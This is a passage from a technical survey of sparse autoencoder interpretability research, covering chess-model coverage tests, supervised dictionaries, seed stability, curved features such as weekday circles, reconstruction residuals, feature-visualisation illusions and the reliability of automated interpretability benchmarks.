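Synthetic activations don't come from a trained network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) took a middle way, using small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. The chess model still makes a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and earlier work had shown that a linear probe can read the position of the pieces from its activations.

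In chess, there are 768 facts to look for, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For each fact, the researchers found the latent that detected it best and recorded that latent's F1 score. They called the average of these scores coverage. They also tried to rebuild the whole board using only latents that were right at least 95 per cent of the time about some fact, predicting the fact whenever one of its latents fired.

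| Method | Chess coverage | Chess board rebuilt | Othello coverage | Othello board rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for the untrained model show that the autoencoders found something the network had learned. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 is more interesting, because nobody could rebuild most of the board if half of the facts were simply missing. Much of the information seems to be there, but spread over latents that are more specific than the facts on the list. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of pieces is reliable about several squares when it fires, but it misses most of the other positions where one of those squares holds the same piece.

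Whether this counts as failure depends on what the network's own features are. The probes, trained on labels, show that "knight on f3" can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses it as a unit. It might use whole arrangements of pieces as well. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own ideas about the game.

The test showed that dictionaries with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, a difference that the usual reconstruction and sparsity scores did not capture. But facts that are easy to guess can inflate the results. Shi and colleagues report that in layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, the rebuilding score was 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares.

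### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary for a task in ordinary English that earlier researchers had studied closely. Given the text *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to*, GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe any such prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

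The researchers computed a direction for each value of each attribute, such as "the repeated name is John". *SAGE* (2024), which uses the same method, describes the calculation. The method subtracts the average activation over all prompts, then uses least squares to fit the directions so that each prompt's three directions add up as closely as possible to what remains. It uses no sparsity penalty, because the labels already determine which directions are on.

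They then tested these supervised dictionaries and ordinary autoencoders in three ways:

- They replaced activations with their rebuilt versions, to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the rebuilt part, to see whether the model then failed.
- They tried to change one attribute, such as the repeated name, by swapping only a few latents. The target was the change in output that came from swapping in the whole activation of a prompt with the other name.
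- They checked whether the latents had meanings in terms of the attributes, and whether those meanings agreed with what the latents did.

In the second test, the researcher can pick different latents for each prompt without having to interpret them, so a dictionary can pass even if its units don't correspond to the three attributes.

The supervised dictionaries did well on all three tests. The autoencoders found latents with clear meanings for the task, but gave less control over the model. Autoencoders trained only on prompts of this kind needed fewer changes to edit an attribute than those trained on general text, but both fell short of the supervised dictionaries. An autoencoder whose directions stayed at their random starting values did markedly worse than those with trained directions. When two attributes shared a place in the network, an autoencoder tended to learn only the stronger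 one, even if the difference was slight.

A supervised dictionary is a demanding standard, but it doesn't establish what the network's own features are. It supports claims of substitutability and causal use only on a single task, for attributes that people chose in advance. It does show that a better dictionary existed for this task and that the autoencoders didn't find it.

### Why the scores can't be combined

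It is tempting to average these results into a single recovery rate, but they measure different things.

| Test | Known answer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, equally common | 3,200 directions | Share with a latent at cosine above 0.8 | 0.1% for BatchTopK, 99.9% for TopK |
| Random features, unequally common | 3,200 directions | Same | 7 to 43% |
| Features with hierarchy and correlation | 16,384 directions | Average cosine after one-to-one pairing | 0.56 to 0.79 |
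| Chess | 768 facts about the board | Average F1 of the best latent | 0.48 |

An average cosine of 0.79 could mean that every latent falls just below the 0.8 threshold, or that most match perfectly and the rest hardly at all. The threshold measure would be 0 per cent in the first case and high in the second. It also allows several features to match the same latent, which one-to-one pairing does not. A dictionary with 4,096 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 16,384 features, however good the method is.

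The chess score doesn't involve directions. In the absorption example, the parent latent has a cosine of 1 but a recall of 60 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The best setting can also depend on the score. On the hierarchical data, one number of active latents gave the best directions, and a different number made latents fire at the right times.

### Do the same latents come back?

For most networks, researchers have no list of true features to check latents against, but they can compare different dictionaries for the same layer. If the latents were the network's own units, a second dictionary should contain them too.

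Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, and adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked something useful for reconstruction, as one would expect if larger dictionaries simply contain more of the same set of features.

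Their other experiment fits that picture less well. They trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 latents, it explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. Chanin and colleagues mention an "Einstein" latent that a meta-SAE split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So some latents in a large dictionary can be split into smaller parts, and some may be combinations that sparsity favoured, like the "red square" latent. But they trained the meta-SAE only on the dictionary's weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the network treats Einstein as a unit or as a combination.

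Training two dictionaries of the same size from different random seeds shows how much the result depends on the seed. Leask and colleagues did this with dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is loose, since two directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.707 and would pass.

A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, also in the survey, looked at which latents reappear across runs. The stable ones carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, however, their directions spanned roughly the same subspace (the set of all points reachable by combining them) in each run.

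For example, in the rotated code for ears and wheels, one run might find latents along the two neuron axes, and another along axes turned by 45 degrees. The runs share no directions, but both pairs of axes span the plane and can describe the same points if the strengths may be negative. Gerasimov and colleagues think the unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same information. They supported this with synthetic data, where repeated runs recovered the correct subspace but different directions within it.

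A stable subspace is useful for a complete pipeline but not sufficient. A researcher can say that the information lies in that subspace and change or remove all of that information at once. But a label for one unstable latent, or a connection drawn from it to another latent, may not correspond to anything in the next run.

Agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. Archetypal dictionaries, a design known for its stability, all start from the same point, so any two runs agree perfectly before training. Brzozowski and Chung found in 2026 that this design had no stability advantage in their experiments when the starting points were independent. Agreement between independent runs doesn't prove identification either. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every run may reach the same wrong answer.

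### What these failures say about superposition

Absorption, splitting and unstable latents don't show that the features were never there, or that networks don't use superposition. Absorption requires only a hierarchy of features and a sparsity penalty. It occurs with two perpendicular features in two dimensions, and Chanin and colleagues produced it with four features in 50 dimensions, where nothing had to overlap. Splitting occurred in artificial clouds that had two features in 100 dimensions.

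The researchers built superposition into the synthetic test, which had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and three of the four autoencoder designs still missed most of the features. An autoencoder's failure on a real network could therefore occur with or without superposition.

The same caution applies to successes, since splitting can produce more latents without new features behind them. Stronger support for superposition comes from directions that researchers fix in advance and test causally. Makelov and colleagues say that their supervised dictionaries show superposition in GPT-2 Small, and they believe this was the first such result on a realistic language task. The result covers the names and positions in one kind of sentence.

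Evidence against superposition would have to concern the network's own representation. Some of the mixed neurons that first suggested superposition may be mixed for other reasons, such as the random starting weights. Some features may also be curved or active on most inputs, which would break the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues argue that such features would limit where the theory of superposition applies but would not refute it.

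## What if features are not single directions in one layer?

A sparse autoencoder can only return fixed directions in one layer. If the network's features have a different form, a larger dictionary won't recover them as single units. Features might be curved, active too often for a sparse code, or spread over several layers, and they might combine in ways that addition can't express. There is some evidence for most of these possibilities, but simpler explanations account for some of that evidence.

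### Circles of days and months

A network could give each day of the week its own direction or place all seven around a circle in a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. A position on a circle has no independent coordinates. If the radius is 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0.

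To look for such features, they grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months did too in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

The team then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. For each layer, they found a plane in which the days lay near evenly spaced points on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so that other traces of the original day couldn't interfere. In early layers, this changed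 the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

A plane taken from the autoencoder's latents worked nearly as well as the plane fitted with labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. So a group of latents can capture a useful two-dimensional object even if none of them represents it alone.

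These tests show that the plane encodes the day of the week and that the models' answers depend on it. They don't show that every circle is part of a computation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Their method may have missed others, or there may not be many.

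### Seven points or a ring?

If the weekday circle is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the days of the week are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they moved along the curve at layer 28, near the output, the changes were smoother, like those Wurgaft and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026.

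They also tested what could fill the gaps between days. When they combined 22 clock times with each day, 99.8 per cent of the variation between the hours lay outside the weekday plane. Shifts within the plane were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. When the model had to predict a train's departure time, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

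Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation along one day's radius toward the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, seven clusters remained.

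This is good evidence against reading the weekday circle as a clock. It is weaker evidence about curved features in general, because there are only seven days to represent, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names. The team cites another 2026 study, by Feucht and colleagues, in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use that circle for the computation.

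### How word counts can produce a circle

Circles can also form without any circular feature. Suppose a collection of texts mentions the four seasons, and each season's name has a correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the correlations are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

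The largest pattern PCA finds here, with a variance of 2, is all four words becoming more or less common together, which doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two patterns, $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, each have a variance of 1. If we use these two as coordinates, spring is at $(1,0)$, summer at $(0,1)$, autumn at $(-1,0)$ and winter at $(0,-1)$. The seasons form a circle in calendar order, although we started with four separate words.

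Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same effect in a trained network. They used the small ReLU autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but replaced its artificial features with 10,000 common words, each marked as present or absent in a passage of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, the network's directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and its direction was correspondingly closer to theirs.

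Interference between these features can be useful. If a passage mentions December, it is more likely to mention Christmas, so overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In the pentagon, where features were independent, interference only added error. In wider autoencoders, the month directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports a circle of months without using a neural network, from counts of how often month names appear near one another in 17 million words of Wikipedia. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the explanation to historical dates, which form open curves, and places, which form curved maps. In each case, how often two words occur together depends mainly on the distance in time or space between the things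 they name.

These results explain how a circle can arise, but a network could still use a circle that began as a statistical by-product. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish such arrangements from values that a task requires. In one experiment, a small network had to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities. No pair appeared twice, so the network couldn't rely on which cities tended to occur together. It learned the cities' coordinates, and a map appeared in its activations. Keeping only the directions for those coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

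### Counting characters in Claude

A language model similarly has to track its position when it breaks lines in fixed-width text. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

They found that the model represents the character count along a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse latents divide the curve into sections, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far the line is from its limit. Later, the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

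A curve has an advantage over a straight line here. If the count is a position on a line, a weighted sum of the activations can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so it can't be highest at 40 characters and lower on both sides. On a circle, it can. A rotation can also compare two positions. If the count is at angle $\theta$ and the line width at angle $\phi$, rotating the width back by $\alpha$ and taking the dot product gives

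$$\cos(\phi-\alpha-\theta),$$

which is largest when the two angles differ by $\alpha$. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but this shows why a twist would help to measure the remaining space.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the model. They also found character sequences that disrupted its counting, which they call "visual illusions". Although their work covers only one skill in one model, it is stronger evidence for a curved feature than the weekday circle, because the task requires a graded quantity and they describe how the model uses it.

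### How latents divide up a curve

An autoencoder can reconstruct a curved feature exactly and still obscure it. For example, if a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point. But a point midway between two of them requires a strength of 1 from each, for a total of 2, while a latent pointing straight at it would require only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours adding more latents around the circle.

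If only one latent can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of 5 per cent, and 32 reduce it to 0.3 per cent. Adding more latents keeps improving the reconstruction, even though the network has only one feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five designs of autoencoder at layer 19 and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They then looked at concepts such as temperature, colour, age and the years, whose activations formed curves or surfaces. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for such shapes.)

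The researchers distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a curve, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve. In shattering, separate latents each cover a different section. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve. They found dilution in Llama, where the reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. For the years, some latents fired on every tenth year, depending on the last digit, while the firing of others depended on the decade.

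They also built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The latents captured the shapes best when about four were active at once. With more active latents, the representation became diluted, so the same network could appear to have different kinds of units depending on a setting the researcher chose.

Bhalla and colleagues think tiling could explain why dictionaries change from one random seed to the next, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into sections. It could also explain why changing one latent often steers a model badly, because the change can push the activation off the curve. However, absorption and unstable latents also occur in synthetic data without curves, so tiling can't be the whole explanation.

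Recovering a curve from its latents requires knowing which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but when Bhalla and colleagues compared methods, this one failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperature. Measures of which latents fired together, or avoided firing together, worked better. The comparison used only three latents for each concept, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround. They did use it to find one structure they hadn't been looking for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

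### What the latents leave out

The SAE residual is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

$$r=h-\hat h.$$

Researchers sometimes call an autoencoder's reconstruction error "dark matter", a term that can also cover any computation their methods leave unexplained. For the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, this error was up to 35 per cent of the variance.

Some of the residual may come from features that are active on most inputs. A sparsity penalty adds to the training loss every time such a feature is active, so training may leave the feature out or split it up. But the residual also contains ordinary reconstruction errors. If an autoencoder returns every feature at 90 per cent of its true strength, the residual is one tenth of the activation, and multiplying the activation by 0.1 predicts it perfectly even though no feature is missing. Being able to predict the residual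 therefore shows that it has structure, but doesn't show what kind of structure it is.

The residual does seem to matter to the network's output. In a 2024 forum post, Gurnee compared an autoencoder's error with a random error of the same size and found that the autoencoder's error changed the model's output between 2 and 4.5 times as much. Claflin (2026) repeated the test in *Feature Integration Spaces* and found a ratio of about 3. So the error affects directions that the network is sensitive to, although this could be because features are missing or because the autoencoder distorts the ones it has.

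One might hope to settle the matter by training larger dictionaries and seeing where the error stops falling. Researchers can fit a curve such as

$$E(M)=E_0+cM^{-a},$$

where $M$ is the number of latents and $E_0$ is the error that would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. Suppose the error is 0.40 at first, 0.30 with four times as many latents and 0.25 with sixteen times as many. The improvement halves at each step, so the fitted floor is 0.20.

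But the same measurements fit an error that eventually goes to zero almost as well. If half of the initial error halves at each step and the other half falls by only 1 per cent, the three values are 0.40, 0.298 and 0.246. Rare features could produce such a slow decline, since each needs a very large dictionary before it gets its own latent. The fitted floor also depends on the design of the autoencoder and on how many latents can be active. If 80 features are present and only 50 latents can be active, some error can remain however large the dictionary is.

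Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and found that the training loss fell approximately as a power law with computing power. The loss showed no sign of levelling off in the range they tested, but it included the sparsity penalty as well as the reconstruction error, so it doesn't measure the residual alone.

### Combinations that addition cannot express

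Claflin proposes a more specific explanation for the residual, that a layer represents both which features are present and how they combine. In his example, "surprise" produces joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". An autoencoder that only adds up latents would have no separate way to represent the effect of the combination.

He added a component that uses the products of pairs of latents:

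$$\sum_{i<j} q_i q_j z_i z_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $q_i$ is a learned list of numbers, multiplied entry by entry. A second added component was linear. Claflin tested the method on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, using 50,000 latents and 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41 per cent, from 0.275 to 0.162. It also reduced the error in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, by 51.9 per cent. But the linear component alone reduced it by 50.9 per cent, so the products added only one percentage point. The products alone reduced it by 8.6 per cent, most of which overlapped with the linear gain. In an earlier version, which predicted the residual of a finished autoencoder from its latents, linear terms also made up most of the correction (95.5 per cent).

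The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The paper reports an error of 0.136 for its original autoencoder, lower than the joint model's 0.162. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the linear combinations as ordinary latents.

The best evidence for real nonlinear combinations comes from an intervention in which Claflin changed the strength of one unit that responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion. The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal or casual (p = 0.027). This is suggestive, but it concerns one unit chosen from 7,500, and the texts that activated such units most strongly did not make clear what the units represent. Activation often peaked on the word "that" or a closing bracket. The study shows that products can improve a reconstruction slightly, but the claim that networks have a separate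 code for combinations remains largely untested.

### Features spread over several layers

Training an autoencoder on one layer also assumes that each feature is contained entirely in that layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly to reduce "cross-layer superposition", in which a feature is spread across several layers.

A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several layers at once. If $h^{(l)}$ is the activation of layer $l$, it computes one set of latents from all of them and gives each latent a separate direction in every layer:

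$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l u_i^{(l)}\cdot h^{(l)}+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(l)}=c^{(l)}+\sum_i z_i v_i^{(l)}.$$

A crosscoder can represent a feature that persists through twenty layers with one latent instead of twenty. But crosscoders are large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, so a crosscoder with 65,536 latents would need about 17 billion weights, roughly twice as many as the model. Separate autoencoders of that size for every layer would need the same number of weights in total, but would produce 32 times as many latents.

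A latent with directions in several layers doesn't prove that the network represents the feature jointly. Consider two layers, each with one number, and a feature of strength $s$. If the feature simply persists, both layers contain $s$. In a joint representation, a second feature of strength $t$ might be mixed in, so that the layers contain

$$h^{(1)}=s+t,\qquad h^{(2)}=s-t.$$

Neither layer determines $s$ by itself, but half their sum does. The crosscoder's latent for $s$ would have a direction of 1 in each layer, just as it would if $s$ persisted across the layers. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to try recovering the feature from each layer alone. The representation is joint, rather than a persisting feature, if only the combination of layers recovers $s$ and not every layer by itself.

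### What a better decomposition would need

For curved features, a method would have to return a whole plane or larger space as one unit, together with the position inside it. One way to remove the incentive for tiling is to change the penalty. Suppose two latents at right angles, which can be positive or negative, represent a point on a circle of radius 1. The usual penalty, $|z_1|+|z_2|$, is 1 along either axis but 1.41 halfway between them. Replacing it with

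$$\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$$

gives 1 at every angle, so there is no longer any benefit in adding latents that point in between. The researcher would still have to decide which latents to group. And if Gupta and colleagues are right about the weekdays, a continuous plane would be the wrong unit for them, because most of its positions would mean nothing to the network. A method would need to test those positions before treating the whole curve as a feature.

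Capturing dense features would require units that can stay active without a constant penalty, but simply allowing more active latents can cause dilution. A method that models products of features has to be compared with a larger linear dictionary that uses the same resources, since otherwise the improvement may only reflect extra capacity. Finding features spread jointly across layers would require a method that takes several layers as input, and then evidence that no single layer is enough.

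## Can a recovered unit be described correctly?

A label such as "floppy-ear detector" is meant to hold for every input, but whoever wrote it looked at only a few pictures or texts. It can be wrong even when the unit is one of the network's own features, and it can look right when the unit is an arbitrary direction. Researchers have found both problems, first with optimised images and later with written descriptions.

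### Networks with misleading pictures

Feature visualisation adjusts an image until it strongly activates a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the resulting image shows how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, and began by building networks in which it does not.

Their first design exploits the fact that optimised images look unlike photographs. Let $F$ be the activation of the original unit, and let $D$ be the activation of a second unit whose favourite image is whatever the builder likes, such as the *Mona Lisa*. A small classifier outputs $E=1$ for photographs and $E=0$ for images from the optimiser. In simplified form, the new unit computes

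$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. On a photograph the second term is zero, so $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation the first term is zero, so $A$ equals $D$ and the picture shows the *Mona Lisa*. The classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time, and adding the circuit to InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

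A second design needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Sabotage of this kind mainly concerns an auditor examining someone else's model, so the team also studied unmodified networks. In InceptionV1, they compared the activations produced by an image optimised for a class with those produced by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimised crocodile image resembled those for photographs of flowers or pizza about as much as those for photographs of crocodiles. This comparison used only images optimised for the output classes, so it is less direct evidence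 about images optimised for hidden channels, which made up most of Olah's examples.

The paper also proves limits on what a perfect visualisation could show. Suppose a researcher knows which images activate a unit most and least, and that these activations are 1 and 0. Guessing 0.5 for any new image can't be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extreme images but respond very differently to others. With a single input between 0 and 1, for example, $x$ and $x^{10}$ have the same extremes, but at $x=0.8$ they equal 0.8 and 0.11. The limit holds even if the researcher knows that the unit's activation only rises with its inputs.

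This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real units differ this much. Geirhos and colleagues write that they still consider feature visualisation potentially useful for analysing hidden representations, not a "dead end", and hope to see networks designed to make it reliable. They also report very preliminary evidence that people find a unit easier to interpret when its optimisation starts along a straighter path.

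### Patterns in random directions

Researchers who study language models usually look at real text that activates a unit. This avoids unnatural inputs but creates a different problem, which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They listed the sentences that most activated each neuron in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model.

The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection suggested a clear interpretation, but the three had nothing in common.

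To see how general this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

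The samples are small, but the gap between the first two rows and the last is large. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together, so that the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences. The four collections they used also occupy separate regions, so each has a different cluster at the far end. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

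A convincing theme in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction means anything. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiment on images supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that all descriptions are illusions. BERT's final-layer coordinates don't come directly from a ReLU, so there was less reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, and recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets.

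### How automated interpretability works

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers have language models write and test the descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a typical version of this procedure:

1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. Collect up to 15 passages that activate each latent most strongly.
3. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to write a short description, such as "math expressions".
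4. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
5. Give the description to a second GPT-4o-mini and ask it to predict which passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. This test is stricter than looking for a theme, because a label that fits only the strongest examples loses points on the weaker ones. But if all the passages come from the same collection, a description that works only on that collection can still score well.

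The score is also easy to misread, because half of the test passages activate the latent, whereas in ordinary text perhaps one in a thousand might. Suppose the second model is right about 90 per cent of the activating passages and 90 per cent of the others, for a score of 0.90. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 would activate the latent. Using the description, the second model would pick out 90 of these, along with 9,990 passages that don't activate it.

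Random passages are also easy to reject. If a latent fires only for golden retrievers but is described as "dogs", the test barely penalizes the description for being too broad, because few random passages mention dogs. Passages about other dogs would be a harder test, like the similar-class photographs in Colin and colleagues' human experiment.

Better descriptions don't necessarily mean better units. According to Shi and colleagues, the larger dictionaries in *SAEBench* scored better on automated interpretability for every design, even though absorption got worse for most of them. Absorption barely affects the score because a latent for words starting with S that never fires on "short" can still be described accurately for the words it does fire on, and a random test passage will seldom reveal that it misses "short".

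### Dictionaries with random parts

If automated interpretability scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned the network's features, they should fall when the autoencoder is prevented from learning some of those features. *Sanity Checks* tested this with three controls, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values. The second let them move, but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to.

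The paper's abstract gives an automated interpretability score of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. For BatchTopK, the near-random decoder scored 0.88. The results below are for the same dictionaries on other tests at layer 12. "Probing" means predicting a concept from one or five latents, and "editing" means changing one fact about something, such as a city, without changing others.

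| Test | Fully trained | Near-random decoder | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The abstract compares trained dictionaries with the best control on each test, which can differ from test to test. The near-random decoder matches the trained dictionary on editing but falls well behind when the probe uses five latents. Across the layers, models and designs in the paper's appendix, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

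The interpretability result is also fairly simple to explain. The score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the first two controls let the encoder learn. The more relevant control fixed the encoder at random weights, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. That share is surprisingly high for random weights, but still far from parity with a trained encoder.

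The "near-random" decoders could also learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. However, a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, reduced the scores for single-latent probing and editing only to 0.64 and 0.68.

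So a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, though the controls don't show that training is useless. *Sanity Checks* calls its findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Trained dictionaries do clearly better on some other tests. They gave more control than randomly fixed directions in Makelov and colleagues' experiment with names, and in chess they far outperformed dictionaries trained on an untrained model. Both tests have correct answers that don't depend on how anyone describes a latent. In *SAEBench*, trained dictionaries also beat neurons, principal components and raw activation coordinates on probing and automated interpretability, although raw coordinates are a weak baseline for interpretability.

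### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Researchers use the eight measures in *SAEBench* to decide which autoencoder designs to develop further. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined six of the benchmark's evaluations. Its simplest check evaluated one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. Automated interpretability scores were fairly steady, averaging 0.839, but two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.02 between the trained BatchTopK dictionary and its near-random control only just meets that standard, and *Sanity Checks* ran that test once.

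Two other measures did much worse. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than others. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094, only slightly more than the smallest reliable difference, 0.083. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing latents can correct a deliberately biased classifier. With 500 latents removed, scores on both measures fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse.

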